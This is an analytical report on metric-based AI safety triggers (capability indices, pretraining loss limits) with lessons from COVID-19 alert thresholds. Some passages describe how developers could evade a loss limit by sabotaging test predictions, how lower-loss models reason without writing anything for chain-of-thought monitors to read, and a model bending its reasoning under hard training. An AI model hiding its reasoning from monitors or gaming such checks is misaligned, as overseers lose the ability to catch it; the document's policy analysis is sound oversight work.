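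The 2024 acceleration also shows why the second condition is necessary. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A rule based only on the slope would have flagged automated research when people had found a better way to train models. Anthropic likewise attributed the Mythos Preview jump to human research, though it did not share the details.

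A more basic objection is that the slope may reflect how the scale works. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where a statistical model determines the spacing between scores, so the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Researchers also design new benchmarks in response to what current models can and cannot do. Lewis argues that a shared flaw in the tests could explain why the index and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024, so their agreement may not confirm a real acceleration. One way to check would be to refit the index for each new model using only tests that existed before that model.

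*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect rapid acceleration. The method assumes that the pace of progress changes at a single moment, but Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the paper that real accelerations may be more continuous. This is a serious limitation for automated research, where each model might speed up work on the next one a little more, with no obvious break in the trend.

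METR's investigation inside Anthropic provides evidence that does not depend on the graph alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings as showing that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This makes it less likely that the acceleration is an artefact of the scale. But METR's interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the threshold lies well inside it. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic already has.

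### A limit on the level or on the rate

A commitment could set a limit on the score, such as 165, or on how fast the best score rises. A limit on the score is simpler, but any revision to the index can move a model across it. At a growth rate of 13.6 points a year, a 3-point revision equals about 2.6 months of progress (3 ÷ 13.6 × 12). Such a revision could stop the sale of an existing model, or let a company release one more model before its safeguards are due.

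As with METR's time horizon, revisions to the index affect the growth rate less than the level. Adding 3 points to every model's score would leave the gaps between models the same, and stretching the scale by 10% would not change the ratio of the new pace to the old one.

A rate limit has the disadvantage of being slow to detect a change. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.4 Pro runs from 156.10 to 161.24, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points if the errors are independent. If progress doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the best models would pull ahead of the old trend by about 1.2 points a month, and the gap would take more than three and a half months to reach two standard errors. By then the best models would have gained over 8 points, which would have taken seven months at the old pace.

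Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 6 points above Epoch AI's trend, or five months ahead of it. The trend, fitted to Epoch's September data, gave 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the score was just inside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues called it "just one data point". A limit of 170 on the score would have applied to Fable 5.2 immediately, whereas a careful limit on the rate of increase would have had to wait for more models to establish whether progress had sped up.

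Developers can also affect the measured rate by timing their releases. A company that has made a sudden advance could sell two weaker versions first, each close to the trend. If the company keeps the model to itself, the advance may not appear in the public index at all. Epoch AI's September list has no score for Mythos Preview, the model that stood out most on Anthropic's graph.

Steady progress does not trigger a rate limit, even if it reaches a dangerous level. Epoch AI's trend line rose by about 25 points between September 2024 and June 2026 without changing slope. The rate is therefore useful mainly for detecting automated research, where the acceleration is itself the danger. A commitment on weapons or hacking needs a limit on the level. A rate limit also needs a fixed baseline, as in Anthropic's policy. If the comparison is always with the previous year, a fast pace stops counting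 as fast once it has lasted a year.

### Which version of the index counts

Anthropic's first AECI graph contained an error that a commitment would have to allow for. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that the company accidentally set the October model's score to 130, while Epoch AI gives that score to the June model. Anthropic corrected the error in the Opus 4.7 system card.

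On Epoch AI's September scale, the October model scores 134.29. If someone set it to 130 and left GPT-5 at 150, the gap between them would grow from 15.71 points to 20. A true score of 165 would become 169, and every slope would rise by 27 per cent. This may explain part of the difference between the earlier trend in Anthropic's first card, about 15.6 points a year, and the 13.6 in its second. The ratios of 1.86 and 4.28 would have been the same with either anchor.

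The simplest rule is to use the current score. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses this rule. It settles on Epoch AI's most recent official scores at the end of the year, even if the method has changed. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person who settles the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. That discretion is acceptable for a bet, but a company selling a model needs to know whether its safeguards are due.

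Another option is to freeze the index as it stood when the company made its promise. Epoch AI's implementation is public, so an auditor could keep running the old version. But a frozen list of tests would saturate like any single benchmark, and the index would lose its main advantage.

A better clause would define the limit by reference models, such as "GPT-5 plus three quarters of its lead over the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and calculate it from their latest scores. Epoch AI could then change its anchors without affecting anyone's obligations. The clause should also name the settings the models ran on. An older Epoch AI table lists GPT-5 nano on its high setting at 138.81, while the September table has a single entry for the model, at 141.11. The difference equals about two months of progress.

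Reference models do not help when new tests or methods change how models compare with each other. The commitment could then require scores under both the old and new versions for several months. A revision that moved an unchanged model over the limit would start a review, but one that moved it below the limit would not lift any safeguards until an outside evaluator agreed. Without that requirement, a company would have a reason to lobby for revisions that lower its models' scores.

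### Whether one general score can stand for particular dangers

The main objection to the index as a trigger is that most safety commitments concern biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, and the index measures none of these separately. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test and warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained on virology data could therefore be dangerous despite a low score. Loss of control also depends on how a model tends to behave, and two models with the same score may behave very differently.

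The case for a general score is that abilities have so far risen together. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. The consultant who analysed the AECI found that it accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and used that relationship to predict a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview. METR later estimated about 17 hours, but it had almost no tasks long enough to test the prediction.

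This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two measures that rise steadily over several years will be closely correlated, even if they have little to do with each other. A shared upward trend doesn't show whether a model that is unusually strong for its general score is also unusually dangerous, which is what matters for a safety trigger. METR's tasks also come largely from software, so the correlation is little evidence about biology. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the single score into four skills, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. It also cites earlier work in which Epoch AI found a second pattern in benchmark scores and called it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's models.

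Even a strong correlation leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose models' scores for a dangerous skill have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9 with the general index. Among models with the same index score, the standard deviation for the dangerous skill would still be about 4.4 points (10 × √(1 − 0.9²)). To catch nearly all the dangerous models, a company would have to set its limit about 9 points, or two standard deviations, early. At 14 points a year, that is seven or eight months before a typical model becomes dangerous. Few companies would accept a halt that early, but that would be a reasonable time to start expensive tests for the particular danger.

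A general limit designed for the most advanced models could easily have missed the hacking ability of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 152 in Epoch AI's September table, when the best model scored about 162, though GLM 5.3 may have scored higher than its predecessor.

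Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. On the cyber index, the best downloadable models in October were six to seven months behind the best closed ones. That index includes tests that the general one leaves out, so it is a better basis for a commitment on hacking. However, a model can qualify for one of these specialised scores with as few as two usable benchmarks, so a single faulty or manipulated test could matter almost as much as it would without an index.

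A general score fits automated research better, but it can mislead there too. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, which includes research and writing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees. Those models may still speed up research a great deal when people check and direct their work, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. A company that waited for a model to match its staff could miss this acceleration. The index alone would not show how much of the research AI was doing.

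## OpenAI's proposed limits based on pretraining loss

Epoch AI can score a model only after the developer has finished it and someone has run it on several benchmarks. Pretraining loss is available much earlier. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, and its developer can track the loss daily. A limit on loss could therefore take effect before anyone uses the model, which would remove most of the delay that weakens METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index as triggers.

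### What Pachocki proposed

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for limits based on pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. If so, a measure of how well a model predicts should track the source of new abilities in general. He considers ordinary benchmarks open to interpretation and easy to game, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026).

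The common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", would hold until developers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow the first. The proposal has the same form as Karnofsky's if-then commitments but uses a loss figure instead of a described capability.

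The loss figures OpenAI published with the essay were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once models reach the range from 0.68 to 0.70. He did not know what those capabilities would be and thought companies might not be testing for them. He also expected models in that range to recognise tests more often, and current methods of checking their behaviour to work less well. He wants companies to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge the arguments for their safety, before they first use them.

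Pachocki did not propose 0.70 as the limit. Stanciuc notes that he gave neither a first limit nor a starting date, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he named no adjudicator. Several of his colleagues quickly told critics that they were not making a specific proposal. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the theme in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, quotes its two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before each new capability threshold. He thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

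### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, finds the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

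L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

This is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential, e^L.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms (0.105, 0.693 and 1.609), which is 0.80, and the perplexity is 2.23. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.23 equally likely tokens each time.

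At a loss of 0.99, a model gives the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37 per cent. At 0.80 the probability is 45 per cent, and in the middle of Pachocki's range it is 50 per cent. That last figure has no obvious connection with any particular danger. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Karnofsky began with a danger and looked for a test that would reveal it, whereas anyone who sets a limit on loss starts with the test and has to guess at the danger.

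Pachocki also acknowledged four difficulties, one of which is that the scale has an unknown floor. The loss can never reach zero, because even a perfect predictor cannot always predict which of several sensible names a programmer will give a variable. Near the floor, a small fall in loss might accompany a large gain in ability, in which case equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger advances.

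### Loss per token and loss per byte

Companies split text into tokens in different ways, which changes the loss even if their models predict equally well. Suppose two companies' models give the same probability to a 1,200-byte passage of computer code (a byte is roughly one character), so the negative logarithms add up to 240 for both.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 300 | 400 |
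| Total loss | 240 | 240 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Company B cuts the passage into smaller pieces, and each piece is easier to guess. A common limit of 0.70 per token would stop B and let A continue, although neither model is better than the other. Dividing by bytes corrects this, because the length of the passage in bytes doesn't depend on how anyone splits it:

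loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes).

Company A's loss per byte is 0.80 × 300 ÷ 1,200 = 0.20, and company B's is 0.60 × 400 ÷ 1,200 = 0.20. A limit that allowed company A a loss of 0.70 per token would be 0.175 per byte for every company.

On the day of the proposal, David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on variants of Goodhart's law, wrote in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that a simple comparison of pretraining loss would be unfair to Anthropic. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI's staff answered that adjusting for this was not hard. They were right about the arithmetic, but Manheim objected that a good-faith proposal would not leave rivals to explain why the rule had to change to be fair to them.

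Loss per byte is comparable only if the companies also use the same text, because repetitive code is much easier to predict than a dense mathematical program. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, outsiders can therefore compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves. Nobody can currently tell which company is closer to a common limit.

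### The acceleration in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR on 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same set of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines to the losses, meeting in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The result does not depend on OpenAI's latest internal model, which METR left out of the fit. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

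The acceleration greatly changes how soon any limit would take effect. From a loss of 0.80, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in less than eight months at the new rate and in about four and a half years at the old one. A promise to stop at 0.70 would therefore constrain a company in 2027 at the new rate, but would barely constrain it this decade at the old rate.

The ratio of seven depends partly on a slow early period in which progress was uneven. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 therefore came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a straight line averages that drop with a long plateau. The later line covers less than ten months. The graph also uses release dates, so a company that shortened the time between training and releasing a model would appear to be advancing faster than it was.

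The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. He also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it split text into tokens. If the new method produced 3 per cent fewer tokens from the same code, loss per token would have risen by about 0.027 with no change in the model's ability to predict. That would have hidden more than a year of progress at the old rate and made the later acceleration look sharper.

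Ord also objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, while recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this objection. He measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. The three losses rose and fell together, and his findings hardly changed with the choice of text. This doesn't test OpenAI's curve directly, because OpenAI's training data and test set are private.

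### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve with his response. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because a developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Oaoage gives his figures, which set loss beside the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

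| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anthropic once measured progress of 13.6 points a year for its own models, a rate at which a 22-point gain would take more than a year and a half. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four but still scored 12 points below o3. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

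Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He converted the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to a form that does not depend on tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast.

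If those rates applied to the leading companies, a 10-point advance would take about 17 months under a limit on loss, instead of about 9. The limit would slow progress considerably but would not stop models from reaching a dangerous level. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to closed models, especially if companies can no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into later stages of training. In that case, progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than he measured. Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

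The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer can change the number by choosing a different training setup or evaluation format. The third is that a limit would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Pachocki himself had described one such danger in September, in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that a model that generally thinks in line with human values can learn to bend its reasoning to reach a goal if its developer trains it hard enough on very difficult objectives.

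Limiting loss might also keep models easier to monitor, a safety argument that has little to do with general capability. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki co-wrote, found that models with lower loss reason better without writing anything down, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read their written reasoning. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A limit on loss might therefore slow the growth of unwritten reasoning while pushing companies towards methods that make the written reasoning less trustworthy. The study's proxies for how easily people can monitor a model are imperfect and do not show which effect would be larger.

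In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, Draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link between loss and unspoken reasoning, and asked every leading company to publish how long a task its models can do without written reasoning at each level of loss. OpenAI has already published its figures. Figures from several companies would be a better basis for the limit than extrapolation. Developers could set the limit at the loss where models start to complete, for example, an hour's work without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read. But changes in a model's architecture can also improve unspoken reasoning, so developers would need to revise the limit when architectures changed.

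oaoage reports that Kaplan wants to replace reliance on loss with several measures covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit should prevent, but two of them require much more judgement than loss does, and Anthropic calculates its capability index itself. Kaplan's list partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests without naming a concrete alternative to loss. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan differ mainly over how much weight to give loss.

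Whoever combines the measures will have to decide what happens when a company crosses some limits but not others. If crossing any one limit stops development, a single faulty measure can cause a false alarm. If development stops only when every limit is crossed, a company can avoid the stop by manipulating whichever measure is easiest to manipulate.

### How easily a developer could raise its loss

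Companies have so far wanted a low loss, but under a limit they would want to report a high one. Zach Stein-Perlman and Manheim disagreed on LessWrong about how hard that would be. Commenting on Manheim's post, Stein-Perlman thought it was surely easy to increase perplexity "but only trivially hurt capabilities you care about". Manheim answered that a pretrained model's loss was harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, though he conceded that a developer could do it quite easily by deliberately sabotaging the model's performance on a particular set of test data. They agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would be insufficient.

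Larsen and colleagues illustrate the sabotage with a model that never outputs the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A milder version would be enough to escape a limit. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.66 and the limit is 0.70. The developer trains the model to assign a probability of one in a million to a kind of token that makes up one in 200 of the test's tokens. Each of those tokens now has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to about 0.73, and the model appears to be on the permitted side of the limit.

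An auditor who examined the losses token by token would notice this immediately. A developer could make the change harder to see by flattening all the model's probabilities a little while keeping the tokens in the same order of likelihood. An auditor could reverse that by rescaling the probabilities. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and data, and train the model further to bring out any abilities the developer has hidden.

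Some cases would be hard to classify even with full access. A company might have a sound technical reason to train models to predict several tokens at once, or to split text in an unusual way, and either change might raise the reported loss. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and think that companies could amend the standard as problems appeared. That is plausible if the companies want the limit to work, but they could also use each amendment to relax it.

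Manheim's defence of loss seems right for accidental error but weaker for deliberate evasion. A developer cannot easily get a low loss on fresh text without a model that predicts well, so the number is trustworthy as long as companies compete to lower it, but deliberately raising it takes little skill. Customers see the finished product, not the pretrained model, so a company could report a poor loss without losing sales as it would from a poor benchmark score.

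Companies could also comply honestly with a limit while continuing to discover better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods would accumulate unused. A rival might steal them, or a company might apply them all at once when the limit was lifted or when it decided to break its promise. The company could then soon return close to the original trend. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do good as it stands, because the delay is valuable in itself, but they would like it to restrict research on pretraining methods too. Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power or impose waiting periods before companies use new models.

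### What outside verification would take

OpenAI has published its loss figures, but it is one of the companies that the limits would bind. It chose the text, ran the tests and decided which models to include. METR could recalculate the slope from the published figures, but it could not check the figures themselves from the published data alone. Publication makes it easier to notice if OpenAI later revises a number, but it does not make the number external in the way that a score from Epoch AI is.

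For an independent measurement, a third party would first need to hold a shared test text, which Larsen and colleagues think would be fairly easy to arrange. The text would have to be new to every model, which is why Ivanov used only material that appeared after all his models' training data ended. The publisher would also need to keep replacing the text, and a new collection might be easier or harder to predict than the last. The publisher could correct for this by testing an older model on both collections, if the developer had kept that model available.

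The third party would then have to run the test itself, because a company that received the text could prepare its model for it. Epoch AI and Arena can test products that customers use, but companies rarely offer the public a model straight after pretraining. An evaluator would therefore have to work inside the company or receive special access. It would also need a complete list of large training runs and a way to confirm that the model it tested was the one the company went on to develop. The lowest loss on OpenAI's graph belongs to an internal model, and a company could avoid any limit by not telling the evaluator about such a model.

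Anthropic has plans that could provide some of this access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measures, such as the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. Adding pretraining loss to these measures would be a small step, since developers already record it.

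It is less certain that evaluators could publish the result. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, and Anthropic had a similar concern when it redacted METR's October assessment. But Anthropic released its loss curve in December, which shows that companies can relax this kind of secrecy. To check a commitment, the evaluator might also publish only whether a model had crossed the limit, which would reveal much less to rivals than the exact loss.

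Any such evaluator would need authority as well as access. Pachocki's September essay called for mandatory safety standards that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. His November proposal depends on promises, and a company can usually withdraw both its promise and an evaluator's access.

The evaluator would find it harder to decide when companies could resume. Measuring loss can establish when development must stop, but whether a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring exists is a matter of judgement, and every company waiting at the limit would have an interest in saying that one does. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to continue. The agreement could at least define the milestone as a test. For example, an outside team could plant misbehaviour in models that don't write down any of their reasoning,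 and companies could resume only when their monitors caught a stated share of it.

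## Epidemic alert levels in the COVID-19 pandemic

AI companies have little experience of acting on a published number when acting is expensive. Governments gained a lot of this experience during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many tied restrictions to counts of infections, tests or hospital patients. In most of these systems, the publisher was part of the government that made the rule, so the pandemic provides more evidence about metrics and thresholds than about independent publishers.

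### New York City's 3 per cent rule

In 2020 New York City reopened the largest school system in the United States while most other big American cities kept theirs shut. To reassure parents and teachers, Mayor Bill de Blasio promised to close the buildings if test positivity, the share of coronavirus tests that come back positive, reached a seven-day average of 3 per cent. The teachers' union backed the trigger, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC elementary school students can head back to buildings Dec. 7* (2020).

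On 18 November the average was exactly 3.00 per cent. Officials spent hours checking it before they announced the closure, according to *Mayor de Blasio Holds Media Availability* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2020). Among the city's other indicators, new cases were more than double their warning level (1,212 a day against 550), but hospital admissions were well below theirs (114 against 200). In the schools, only 0.19 per cent of tests were positive. De Blasio acknowledged that his advisers had debated the threshold, but said the city had set a clear standard and had to keep to it.

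New York State published a lower positivity figure for the same city. On 22 November the city reported 3.09 per cent and the state 2.54 per cent. The New York Times' *New York City Hit a 3% Positive Test Rate. Or Did It?* (2020) traced the gap to four differences in method:

| | City | State |
|---|---|---|
| Date given to a test | Day of the swab | Day of the result |
| Tests included | Laboratory PCR tests only | PCR tests and antigen tests, which are faster but miss more infections |
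| Repeated negative tests from one person in a week | Counted once | Counted on each different day |
| Repeated positive tests from one person | All counted | Only the first counted |

The last difference may have been the most important. A member of the governor's task force estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of the city's positive PCR tests came from people who had tested positive before. Removing those tests would lower the city's figure from 3.09 per cent to about 2.5 or 2.6 per cent, close to the state's.

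With 300,000 tests in a week, a positivity of 3 per cent has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, far smaller than the 0.55-point gap between the city's and the state's figures. More data would not have settled whether the city was over the limit, because the two governments had defined positivity differently. WABC's *State makes school decisions once positivity rate is over 3%, Cuomo says* (2020) reported that the schools could have stayed open on the state's figures. The state required ten consecutive days above 3 per cent before it imposed "orange zone" restrictions, whereas the city acted on a single morning's figure.

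Late results kept changing the city's average too. Two days before the closure, Kim and Cruz (2020) reported that health officials had revised the previous day's figure upward. The city based its decision on the figure available each morning, regardless of later revisions. Its health commissioner explained that waiting for complete data would have meant acting on conditions from several days earlier. A commitment based on an AI index that is revised retrospectively could use the same rule.

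However, the city had no rule for reopening schools, and officials were still negotiating the conditions with the state on the day it closed the buildings. Eleven days later, de Blasio dropped the threshold, although positivity had risen to 3.9 per cent. He announced that pupils up to fifth grade could return from 7 December and special-education programmes from 10 December (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor de Blasio Holds Media Availability*, 29 November 2020). Middle and high schools stayed closed. Instead of applying a citywide limit, the city would test a fifth of the pupils in each open school every week and close individual classrooms or buildings after an outbreak. The teachers' union, the UFT, pointed out that the state's 3 per cent closing rules still applied in its red and orange zones.

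In *Mayor de Blasio Appears Live on CNN's New Day* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2020), de Blasio defended the change by saying that the city did not yet know how safe schools could be when it chose 3 per cent. That is a good reason for abandoning the number, since infection in the city had turned out to be a poor guide to infection in classrooms. But the city already had most of that evidence on 18 November. It closed the schools to follow the rule, then reopened many of them when citywide positivity was higher, so the rigid trigger disrupted families without giving them predictability. A clause requiring a review if positivity inside schools stayed very low would have let the city use what it had learned without breaking a promise.

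### Who took the tests in Kiryas Joel

Positivity also depends on who gets tested. Gotham Gazette observed that neither the city nor the state had widespread random testing, so the rate reflected people who had sought a test or had to take one. The rate falls if people with symptoms avoid testing or if more healthy people get tested.

Both may have happened in Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village of 26,000 people north of New York City. In early October the state made it a "red zone", closing schools and non-essential businesses and limiting worship to ten people. The share of the village's tests that came back positive then fell from 34 per cent to 2 per cent within weeks. Irina Gelman, the county's health commissioner, told The Forward that doctors were reporting patients with symptoms who refused to be tested.

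The New York Times' *Virus Rate Fell to 2% From 34% in One Area* (2020) reported similar messages. One doctor wrote that patients were refusing tests because they did not want the health department "bothering them". A caller to a state hotline alleged that community leaders were discouraging tests. The town administrator denied any organised effort and said the village was trying to test everyone about once a week. Some residents felt officials were singling them out for their religion. A volunteer medic rejected the allegations but acknowledged that several relatives of infected people had declined tests, which the medic thought insignificant.

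The state's daily counts for the zone help to separate the two effects:

| Date | Tests | Positive results | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 57 | 21 | 36.8% |
| 22 October | 801 | 13 | 1.6% |

Positive results fell by 38 per cent and positivity by 96 per cent. If the 13 positive results had come from 57 tests, positivity would still have been about 23 per cent, so most of the fall in positivity between these two days came from the extra tests. Gelman attributed the increase in testing to routine tests of pregnant women and surgical patients and to testing drives for people without symptoms. Such tests are legitimate, but they make the new rate incomparable with the old one.

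Governor Andrew Cuomo eased the restrictions, calling the decline "dramatic progress", according to The Forward's *Cuomo eases COVID-19 restrictions in upstate Hasidic hub*. His officials said they had also considered hospitalisations, which had levelled off, and dismissed the reports of refusals as anecdotal. The state had not approved Gelman's request to let her require doctors to report refusals, partly because officials feared it would deter people from seeking care.

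There is good evidence that some residents avoided tests, but only weak evidence that anyone organised this. Nobody measured how much refusals affected the rate. Hospital figures partly support the state's view that the outbreak really was shrinking. But residents had a reason to avoid a test whose result could prolong the closure of their schools and synagogues. The epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo warned that if people see health measures as punitive, "you will drive cases underground".

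### Germany's emergency brake

Germany used a different number, the seven-day incidence, which is newly reported infections per 100,000 residents in a week. Testing more healthy people cannot lower it, because it is not divided by the number of tests. Extra testing can only raise it, by finding more infections, so a district that wanted a low incidence would have had a reason to test less.

Germany's federal emergency brake took effect on 23 April 2021. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), it applied to any city or district where incidence exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, starting on the second day after that. For example, if incidence was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, restrictions began on Friday. A household could then meet only one other person and that person's young children,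 and residents had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. unless an exemption applied. The restrictions took effect automatically, although local authorities had to announce the dates.

To leave the brake, a district had to stay below 100 on five consecutive working days, and the restrictions ended on the second day after that. The limit for entering was also 100, but leaving took longer. Without the longer wait to leave, a district with an incidence near 100 could have switched its curfew on and off every few days. The wait before restrictions began allowed a modest rise in infections. If infections were doubling every two weeks, they would grow by about 22 per cent (2^(4/14) = 1.22) in the four days between Monday's reading and Friday's restrictions.

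The law specified a single series of incidence figures, published daily by the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency. This avoided a dispute like New York's, because a district could not choose its own method of calculation. Its health office still supplied the reports behind the figures.

Several groups of residents challenged the law, and the court upheld the restrictions in November 2021. It accepted the automatic link to incidence because incidence gave the earliest warning of rising infections, indicated the coming burden on hospitals, and was easy for the public to look up and understand. People could foresee when the prohibitions would apply, so the rule was specific enough to support fines. The court held that parliament had discretion to choose 100 as the threshold, given what scientists knew in April, but did not decide whether it was the best one. In a separate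 ruling, the court upheld the school closures, as IamExpat reported.

Under the judgment, a law that is valid when parliament passes it can become unconstitutional later if its original assumptions stop being true, which matters for any long-lived trigger. The longer a restriction lasts, the less parliament may rely on an uncertain forecast when it could have obtained better evidence. The emergency brake never reached that point because it expired on 30 June. In *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court counted in the law's favour both its short duration and its limitation to districts above the threshold.

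The government had also adjusted the rule without changing the number. When the law took effect, only 6.9 per cent of the population had received two vaccine doses, and the restrictions applied to vaccinated people too. On 8 May an ordinance exempted vaccinated and recovered people from some of them.

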